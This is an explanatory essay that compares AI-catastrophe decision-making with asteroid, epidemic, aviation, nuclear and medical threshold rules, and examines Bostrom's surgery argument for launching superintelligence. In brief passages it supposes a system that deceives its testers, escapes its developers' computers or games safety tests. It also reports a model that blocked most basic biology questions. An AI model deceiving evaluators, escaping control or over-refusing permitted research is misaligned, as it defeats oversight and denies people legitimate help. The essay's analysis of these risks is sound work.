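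Astronomers expect the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then collapse, so an estimate that more than doubles in three weeks before collapsing isn't necessarily a mistake. Early measurements show only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a very long line. Suppose the line is 100 times as long as Earth is wide, Earth lies on it, and every point is equally likely. The chance of impact is then 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance is 3 percent. Usually a later measurement shortens the line so that it no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

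So the warning was not a mistake, and it required little more than telescope time and some meetings. The agencies could reasonably wait because they expected decisive measurements within weeks. No comparable measurement is scheduled to settle whether superintelligence is dangerous.

### Epidemics

Under WHO's International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The regulations set no probability threshold. Countries must report events that may qualify within 24 hours of assessing them. WHO's Director-General decides whether there is an emergency after consulting the affected countries and, normally, a committee of experts.

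When COVID-19 appeared, the International Health Regulations did not define a pandemic, and WHO and its members were slow to respond, according to Think Global Health. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) therefore added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", which has applied since 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). To qualify, a disease must be spreading widely across several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. Because the definition includes high risk, WHO can declare the emergency before the worst has happened.

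Under either declaration, the Director-General must issue recommendations, but governments are free to ignore them. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the amended rules. The emergency ends when the Director-General finds that the event no longer meets the definition.

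WHO applied these rules in the Ebola epidemic of 2026. It reports that on 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Director-General declared an international emergency within two days. At that point, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than had been detected. There was no approved vaccine or treatment, and WHO treated the uncertainty about the outbreak's size as a reason to act.

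The WHO Director-General declared the emergency before convening the expert committee, the first time any Director-General had done so, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision, including the judgement that this was not a pandemic emergency. Uganda postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people. WHO told other countries to keep their borders open, because closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

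In 2014, WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak, when 932 people had already died. The death toll eventually passed 11,000. WHO declared the 2026 Ebola emergency in Congo and Uganda much sooner, but the declaration did not contain the disease. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In August, the expert committee had warned WHO that basic measures, such as isolating patients and tracing their contacts, were not consistently reaching enough people, partly because of armed conflict and distrust of the authorities. Uganda, however, had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Its outbreak was much smaller, and there was no war in the affected area.

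### Aircraft and nuclear power stations

Aviation regulators can order airlines to stop flying a type of aircraft. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, as a US House committee later revealed. The FAA considered the risk tolerable for the few months that new software would take.

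On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA at first saw no evidence to justify a grounding. It gave the order only on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, until the FAA approved new software and pilot training.

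Nuclear regulators set limits on risk before an accident happens. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. An operator below that limit must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The risk becomes broadly acceptable at about 1 in a million per year.

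Many estimates of AI risk are far above this limit. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over 20 years, is a risk of about 1 in 190 per year for everyone on Earth, more than 50 times what the British rule allows. But a nuclear operator calculates the risk for a particular design, partly from the failure records of pumps and valves, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

| Hazard | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | When it ends |
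|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Over 1% chance of impact by an object larger than 10 metres | IAWN | Notice to the UN and SMPAG | The chance falls below 1% |
| Epidemic | Extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a joint response | WHO's Director-General | Non-binding recommendations | The event no longer meets the definition |
| Aircraft | Evidence of an unsafe design | National regulators | Airlines stop flying it | The regulator approves a fix |
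| Nuclear plant | Risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public | National regulator | The operator reduces the risk or does not run the plant | The operator shows that the risk is below the limit |

Of these bodies, only the aviation and nuclear regulators can compel action, because companies need their approval for products. IAWN and WHO mostly advise governments, which are free to disagree. AI is also a product, so a national regulator could in principle order a model out of use, as it can ground an aircraft. It could not do so in a rival country, so a worldwide halt would depend on the same voluntary cooperation as the response to an epidemic.

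### A false alarm and a false reassurance

In early 1976 a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It seemed related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Few experts thought another pandemic likely, but none could rule it out, and making enough vaccine for the winter would take months. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire country.

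The virus never spread beyond the base. About 45 million people received the vaccine between October and mid-December. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, and officials suspended the campaign. Schonberger and colleagues (1979) found 532 people who developed the syndrome after vaccination, and estimated that the vaccine caused just under one case for every 100,000 adults who received it. The vaccine's benefits would have outweighed this risk in a pandemic, but because none occurred, it did only harm.

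David Sencer, who led the Centers for Disease Control during the campaign, lost his job soon afterwards. Sencer and Millar (2006) still maintained that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, criticised officials for treating the manufacture and use of the vaccine as a single decision. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else.

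Officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila made the opposite error in 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken the city for months, and on 31 March a national commission of experts met there to discuss them. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. In fact, a series of small earthquakes slightly raises the chance of a large one. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor but stayed inside because of the reassurance.

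Evacuating L'Aquila would still have been hard to justify, because the chance of a major earthquake in any one week remained well below 1 percent. Van Stiphout and colleagues (2010) calculated that such evacuations are rarely worth their cost, and suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings and the poorest ground. De Bernardinis could have told residents that the danger had risen a little and that sleeping outside was sensible. In both cases officials had a less damaging option that would have served them well whether or not the disaster came.

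### Climate emergencies

Politicians can also declare an emergency without setting any threshold or taking any measures. The British House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019 by approving an opposition motion that gave the government no new powers or duties. Canada's House of Commons passed a similar motion on 17 June, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline. More than 2,300 national and local governments have made such declarations.

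Some places that declared a climate emergency took further steps. In June 2019 Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. But the government's climate advisers had recommended the target the day after the declaration, in a report that had taken them months, so Parliament might well have adopted it anyway. Climate change arguably fits the definition of an emergency, because each year of emissions adds to the warming, but the declarations didn't shorten or set aside many normal procedures. A parliament could likewise declare an AI emergency without treating AI as one. IAWN never called the asteroid 2024 YR4 an emergency, yet its warning led observatories around the world to change their plans.

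### Price's low bar

The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday as fearmongering. In his view, many leading researchers were warning of a catastrophe that could kill eight billion people, so anyone dismissing the warning needed to be extremely sure it was wrong, and *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to be that sure.

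Price bases part of his argument on the consequences of different mistakes. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss very few heart attacks, while criminal courts would rather acquit some guilty people than convict innocent ones. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

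Some official systems already follow Price's principle. The Torino scale rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by their size and their chance of impact. For asteroids less than about 100 metres wide, the rating falls to zero once the chance drops below 1 in 1,000, according to Smithsonian magazine. *2024 YR4* (2026) explains that a larger asteroid gets the same rating at a lower chance of impact. Britain's nuclear regulator likewise sets a stricter limit for disasters, under which the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 per year.

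IAWN's notification rule departs from the principle, because the threshold is 1 percent for both an object 15 metres wide and one the size of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. By Price's reasoning, governments should hear about the larger object at a far lower probability. They probably would, because astronomers publish much smaller risks. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) gives one in a million as the usual threshold of concern for asteroid warning systems.

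As in cancer care, a small risk is enough to justify a closer look, but more demanding action requires a larger one. An asteroid gets a closer look if its chance of impact is one in a million, but countries start preparing on the ground only at 10 percent. Price mostly argues about attention, but he also asks how safe AI ought to be, and takes commercial aviation as a very rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. It isn't clear what would count as a flight, though. The limit would be much stricter if it applied to the whole future of AI than if it applied to each new model.

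Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, because a critic can always imagine a disaster bad enough to matter even at a tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. He accepts that the worry is reasonable and that any practical answer has to rely on expert judgement, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This is a good reply for anyone who trusts those figures, but it makes his argument depend on the quality of the experts' estimates.

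The swine flu campaign is a harder test, because officials followed Price's advice to take an unlikely but terrible danger seriously. Their mistake was to vaccinate 45 million people before the virus had spread. Price's principle gave them good reason for watching for new cases and manufacturing a vaccine, but not for mass vaccination. Applied to AI, it supports investigating the risk and preparing measures that take a long time to set up. It does not by itself justify an immediate shutdown, because it accounts for the harm of ignoring a real danger but not the harm of a false alarm.

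## When to act before the danger is certain: decision models

Doctors have a formula for the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. It compares the harm of leaving the disease untreated with the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. A version of the formula gives the probability of an AI catastrophe above which a pause is justified. Similar calculations can also support building superintelligence soon, if ageing counts as the disease and AI as the treatment.

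### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, assuming that no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, retrace the argument. The patient either has the disease or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient, meaning how much better off that patient is with treatment than without it. Let H be the harm of treating a healthy patient, who gets the side effects and nothing else. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The doctor should treat when the benefit is larger:

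p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B)

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold. Suppose treatment lowers a healthy person's well-being by 1 unit through side effects and raises a sick person's by 19. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5 percent. Among 100 patients who each have a 5 percent chance of the disease, about five are sick and gain 19 units each, while the other 95 lose 1 unit each, so the gains and losses both total 95. At 6 percent, the gains from treating everyone exceed the losses.

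The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, and is 50 percent when the two are equal. Doctors usually weigh B against H by intuition, and their thresholds vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want nearly 100 percent certainty before giving chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious spot on the lung. The formula gives a threshold that high only if chemotherapy harms a healthy person far more than it helps a sick one. A more likely explanation for the doctors' caution is that they can take a biopsy first.

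### Testing first

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of a test, which replaces the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

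Suppose the same disease, with H = 1 and B = 19, has a test that detects 90 percent of sick people and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones. The formulas in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) put the two thresholds at 0.6 and 32 percent. Outside that range, the test could not change what the doctor does. Below 0.6 percent, a positive result is so likely to be a false alarm that the chance of disease stays under 5 percent, and above 32 percent, even a negative result leaves it over 5 percent.

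These figures assume that the test is free and harmless. If it does half as much harm as needless treatment, the range in which it is worth doing shrinks to between 3.5 and 14 percent. When the disease is advancing, waiting for the result is part of that harm. Anyone who proposes more research on AI risk before acting is therefore assuming that the findings could change the decision and that the danger won't grow much in the meantime.

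Doctors often depart far from the formula. de Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of tuberculosis, which doctors often have to treat without a firm diagnosis. The calculated threshold for treatment was around 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they would treat only if the probability of disease was at least 20 to 50 percent. They seemed to count a death caused by needless treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. When researchers in Rwanda added cost and the doctors' anticipated regret to the calculation, the threshold rose from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, still far below the 52.5 percent that health workers in their study gave intuitively. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real burdens that the formula leaves out, such as pressure on crowded clinics.

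A politician deciding on an AI pause might reason like these doctors, since voters would blame a recession on whoever ordered the pause. The formula treats causing harm and allowing it as equally bad. Anyone who thinks causing harm is worse will want a higher probability of danger before acting, and better forecasts would not resolve this moral disagreement.

In one of the studies, South African clinicians read invented cases of hospital patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. Their choices implied that they would treat a stable patient once the probability of tuberculosis reached about 80 percent, but an unstable one at 3.4 percent, because a patient that ill might not survive a mistaken decision to wait.

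### A pause as the treatment

A pause in AI development has a cost, c, whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Let L be the loss from an AI catastrophe, in the same units, and let r be the fraction of that expected loss that the pause would remove. If the probability of catastrophe without a pause is p, the pause is worth its cost when p × r × L is greater than c, or:

p > c / (r × L)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with different letters. If AI is harmless, the pause only does harm, c, so H = c. If AI is dangerous, the pause saves r × L but still does the same harm, so B = r × L − c. Adding H and B gives r × L.

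Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the same kind of model to patients who have already had a blood clot. They calculate that the drug rivaroxaban prevents about 81 percent of further clots and adds 4.8 percentage points to the risk of major bleeding. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, a patient should take the drug when the chance of another clot without it is above 4.8 / 0.81, or about 5.9 percent. In the trial they drew on, 7.1 percent of the patients on a placebo had another clot, so the drug was just worth taking. If it had prevented only 40 percent of clots, the threshold would have been 12 percent and the same patients should have refused it.

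For AI, suppose a pause costs 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 100, and the pause removes a tenth of the risk. The threshold is then 1 / (0.1 × 100), or 10 percent. It changes a great deal with the effectiveness of the pause:

| Share of the risk that the pause removes | Probability of catastrophe above which it is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

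Doubling the effectiveness of a pause strengthens the case for it as much as doubling the risk does. With these costs, someone who puts the risk at 50 percent but thinks a pause would remove only a hundredth of it should oppose the pause, while someone who puts the risk at 3 percent and thinks a pause would halve it should support one. Most public argument about AI is over the size of the risk (p), but people probably disagree at least as much about how much of it a pause would remove (r), since a worldwide pause has no track record.

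The p in the formula must also be the probability of catastrophe if nobody pauses, whereas p(doom) usually includes a guess about whether governments will act. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two researchers. One expects a halt to cut the risk from 29 percent to 2 percent, which makes r 93 percent, so a halt that costs 1 unit is well worth it. The other thinks a halt would change nothing, so r is zero and a halt isn't worth any cost.

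Low-cost measures can be worthwhile at a much lower probability, even if they remove little of the risk. Suppose a rule that developers must report dangerous test results costs 0.01 units and removes 2 percent of the risk, which gives it a threshold of 0.5 percent. A pause that costs 1 unit and removes 30 percent of the risk has a threshold of 3.3 percent. Someone with a p(doom) of 1 percent should then support the reporting rule and oppose the pause. Similarly, a family doctor refers a patient for tests at a level of suspicion that would not justify an operation.

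The losses from a pause are hard to estimate. Besides lost income, the largest could be deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If L stands for the deaths of all eight billion people, one unit is 80 million deaths. A pause that postponed the end of all disease and ageing by 15 months would lead to about that many deaths. The example's figure of 1 unit is therefore not absurdly high, at least for someone who expects superintelligence to abolish most causes of death as soon as it arrives.

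### Superintelligence as surgery

In the cancer comparison, AI is the tumour and a pause is the treatment. Bostrom instead compares building superintelligence to a risky operation, and ordinary human mortality to the fatal condition it might treat. His patient has advanced heart disease and is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health.

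Bostrom prefers this comparison to the more common one with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play roulette stays safe, whereas everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks what would give them the longest and best lives.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, they have 1,400. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Let x be the probability that it goes badly. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

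(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The method is rough, because people who have reached 30 will on average live past 73. But the error makes little difference, since a baseline of 50 years would lower the limit only to 96 percent.

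The 1,400 years matter much more. In rich countries, roughly 0.07 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level permanently, the average person would live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people. He also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the baseline of 40. The highest risk worth taking is then 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

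Adding up years in this way also assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. But as Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. For someone who values 1,400 years only twice as much as 40, the limit is 50 percent. His later models allow for some of this reluctance, which lengthens the recommended delays somewhat.

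### Fast, then slow

Even MIRI would accept superintelligence once scientists agree that it is safe, so it is more useful to ask when to launch than whether to. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year, but one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting and loses the chance of a very long life.

The best time to launch is when these two effects balance. Write P for the risk of catastrophe at a given moment and k for the rate at which research is reducing it. Let m be the current death rate, 1/40 a year, and n the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Waiting a little longer gains k × P from the lower risk, plus a small amount, n, for the time that people live in the meantime. It loses m × (1 − P), because some people die before a launch that would have saved them. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives:

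P = (m − n) / (m + k)

If the risk is already below this level, the model recommends launching at once. The next table gives the results for several starting points.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
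| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because very fast research soon removes most of the risk, and very slow research brings too little improvement to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Under the model, slower research justifies accepting a higher risk, which many readers will find perverse. A surgeon whose methods never improve is still worth using, but only if the disease really is certain to kill and no other surgeon is available.

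If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its value each year, the best time to launch under the model is after about nine years. Launching then has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone and gives an average life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to about 6 percent, but 63 percent of the people alive at the start would have died by then, and average life expectancy would be only about 507 years.

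The answer also depends on whose life is at stake. At the same rate of progress, a person who expects to live another 60 years should want to launch when the risk falls to about 23 percent. For someone with ten years left, the figure is 66 percent. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have an interest in an earlier launch, and that a society that gives its worst-off members extra weight should move faster.

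He then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. Researchers can study only weaker systems until one capable of becoming superintelligent exists. After that, they can study it directly and use it to help with the work, so he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. A year of waiting therefore improves safety most just after the system is ready and before anyone deploys it widely. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to speed up development until that point and then pause for a few months or a few years.

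This plan needs a system that is safe enough to study but too dangerous to release. If it could deceive its testers or escape from their computers, the pause would begin too late. The developer also needs a large enough lead to pause. Bostrom writes that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, and the first to build such a system might have to release it or lose its lead. Some of his scenarios call for a pause lasting years, which would require an agreement among competitors or governments.

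Bostrom also models safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know the system's chance of causing a catastrophe and starts with seven equally likely values, from 1 to 99 percent. A system with a 20 percent chance fails each test 20 percent of the time. A single pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent, and a single failure raises it to about 80. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. As with Pauker and Kassirer's test, testing is worthwhile only if the result can change the decision, and Bostrom stresses that the people in charge have to be willing to let it. He assumes that a dangerous system doesn't get better at passing the tests.

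A badly designed pause could make things worse. According to Bostrom, it might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or push the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent. Some of these problems raise c in the formula for a pause, and others lower r. If the pause increased the chance of catastrophe, r would be negative, and a higher p(doom) would be a stronger reason to oppose the pause.

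### Objections to the surgery argument

Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's decision to count only people who already exist. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, meaning that effects count only if they are good or bad for particular people. If only people now alive count, human extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Critics reply that people care about what happens after they die, and that it is very selfish for a generation to gamble the whole future to extend its own life.

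Bostrom says in the paper that he has left the wider perspective for future work, and some of his best-known earlier papers argue that the future matters enormously. He told critics online that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it might be part of a sound moral view and so is worth studying separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared only about their living citizens than as if every possible future person counted equally. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the paper's results apply to someone who cares even moderately about the future.

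In the earlier example, the model recommends launching after nine years, at a 32 percent risk. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait about 22 years instead, which would halve the risk to 16 percent. Near the date the model recommends, a few extra years of delay reduce the life expectancy of people alive today only slightly, so even a small concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait.

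*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that concern for future generations is a decisive reason not to accelerate AI. The post argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for eight billion people, but intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe. This supports Bostrom's case only if the machines' future would be about as valuable as a human one, which someone who wants their grandchildren to have grandchildren has no reason to accept.

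Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The arithmetic is then the same for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and for the certain death of 97 percent of people. In the second case, the surviving 3 percent live for 1,400 years each, so the original population averages 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have had. One reader of the paper pointed out that almost everyone would find this bargain monstrous, and that Bostrom's version, in which everyone probably dies, is worse still because the bargain at least leaves some people alive to carry on.

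Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and does not make a 97 percent risk acceptable. His more elaborate models include other considerations. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead.

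The first reply does not fully answer the objection, since the later models can also recommend launching at a high risk, such as 32 percent, and the reader would restate the bargain with that number. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is more promising, but it applies better to a government that declines to ban AI than to a company that switches on a system it thinks may kill everyone. The point about inequality does separate the two cases, but it creates a problem for Bostrom because it also counts in favour of a disaster with no survivors, which few people would consider better than one with some.

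In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) is much angrier about the paper, partly because Bostrom was a major influence on his views about AI. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which Bostrom could make the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral assumption. Bostrom states the assumption clearly and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But the opening line of his abstract, which people are most likely to repeat, likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery without that qualification.

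Häggström also objects that the paper measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. He guesses that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the surgery comparison gives his objection some force, since a surgeon is not allowed to operate without consent just because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. The paper doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

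He is less fair when he stresses that the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year. Someone who expects any real progress on safety would get a different recommendation.

### Careless routes to a good outcome

Many experts think that AI might destroy humanity and also that it might make life wonderful. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future, often hears people weigh a 10 percent chance of extinction against a 30 percent chance of utopia and conclude that AI is worth the risk. She thinks this is a mistake, and compares it to driving to a new job at 200 miles an hour, with a 10 percent chance of dying in a crash on the way and a 30 percent chance that the job will transform your life. Even if the job is worth that risk,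 you should still slow down, because you could get to the same job at a normal speed.

Her argument applies directly to Bostrom's simplest model, which offers only an immediate launch or none. It applies less to his later models, which compare different launch dates but still leave out some alternatives, such as using narrower AI systems to develop treatments for ageing without building anything that could take over. Bostrom acknowledges that if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because so few of them would die in the meantime. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and he treats it as a variation on the main analysis.

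Grace and Bostrom are closer than they might seem. In Bostrom's basic model, each year of delay reduces the expected benefit by a little under 2.5 percent. Even for people who care only about their own lifespans, a careful route that cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent would therefore be worth a delay of up to about two years. If it took ten years, accepting the higher risk would be better for them. One of Grace's readers doubted that AI offers an option comparable to driving at normal speed, because a pause might let a less responsible developer take the lead. The reader guessed that very thoughtful policies might halve the risk. Grace accepts that the other routes could be worse or impossible, but complains that people usually weigh AI's benefits against its risks without first checking those routes.

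### A patient who would rather wait

By Bostrom's reasoning, people at high risk of a deadly disease should be among the most eager for superintelligence to arrive. Emma Pierson, the AI professor who had her ovaries removed at 35, carries the same mutation as her mother, who was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Yet in her June 2026 essay in The Atlantic, Pierson admitted hoping that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, would be a disappointment.

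Pierson has long known the opposite view. When she was 20 and had just learned of her mutation, she met Dario Amodei, then a researcher, outside a Stanford coffee shop. He shared her dream of using AI to detect cancer, became her mentor and helped her enter the field. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which he now runs. In 2024 he predicted that AI might soon pack a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95 percent.

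Pierson doubts this. AI has improved fastest in areas such as chess, where a system can play itself endlessly and see the exact results, but nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients. She also thinks medicine has not made full use of the AI it already has. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, won its developers a Nobel Prize but has not yet transformed drug development. Some systems match or beat radiologists at reading many kinds of scan.

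Slow clinical trials alone would not weaken Bostrom's argument much. If the new treatments took ten years to arrive after a successful launch, the highest risk worth taking in his simplest model would fall only from 97 to 96 percent, because the possible lifespan of 1,400 years is so long. He makes a similar point about trials when he discusses AI just short of superintelligence, but he assumes in his models that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. Pierson's doubts matter more if they mean that a much more capable AI would add little to what doctors could achieve with existing tools. The gain might then be closer to 20 years than to 1,360, and the highest risk worth taking would be about a third, even for people who want only to live longer.

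Pierson has another reason for wanting delay, which Bostrom's basic models leave out. AI will affect much more than medicine, and she thinks institutions are not ready. Her example is Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked most answers to basic biology questions, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down. Pierson writes that she would cheer for building more powerful AI if curing cancer were the only result.

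## Can an expert's probability serve as a diagnosis?

Critics of the cancer comparison often point out that a cancer patient has a biopsy and survival tables, while someone worried about AI has only other people's opinions. The difference matters because the formula for when to treat needs a probability, and if that probability is a guess, the result is no more reliable than the guess.

### What stands behind a clinical figure

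British doctors use an online tool called PREDICT to estimate how long a woman with early breast cancer will live after surgery. Wishart and colleagues (2010) built it from the records of 5,694 women in eastern England. These women are its reference class, the earlier patients whose outcomes it uses to estimate a new patient's. Cancer registries had followed them for years, so the researchers knew who had died and when. They then tested the tool on 5,468 women from the West Midlands whose records they had not used to build it. Its estimates implied that 18.3 percent of these women would die within eight years, and 17.5 percent did.

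A forecaster is well calibrated if events occur about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about a tenth of the events the forecaster rates at 10 percent occur.

Doctors do much worse when they rely on judgement alone. Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long 468 terminally ill patients would live after entering hospice care. The doctors had seen many people die and knew these patients, but only a fifth of their predictions came within a third of the actual survival time, and on average they overestimated survival about fivefold.

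There are no comparable past cases on which to base a p(doom), because nobody has built a superintelligence. Nobody can check its calibration either, because no one would survive the catastrophe to do so, and a forecaster who said 10 percent already expected that it wouldn't happen. Forecasters reach the figure by judging how convincing they find a series of arguments about whether companies will build such a system, whether it will have dangerous aims and whether people could stop it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components and calls estimating them "a daunting task". When it appeared, nobody seemed to have asked experts for the four numbers separately.

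### What individual researchers have said

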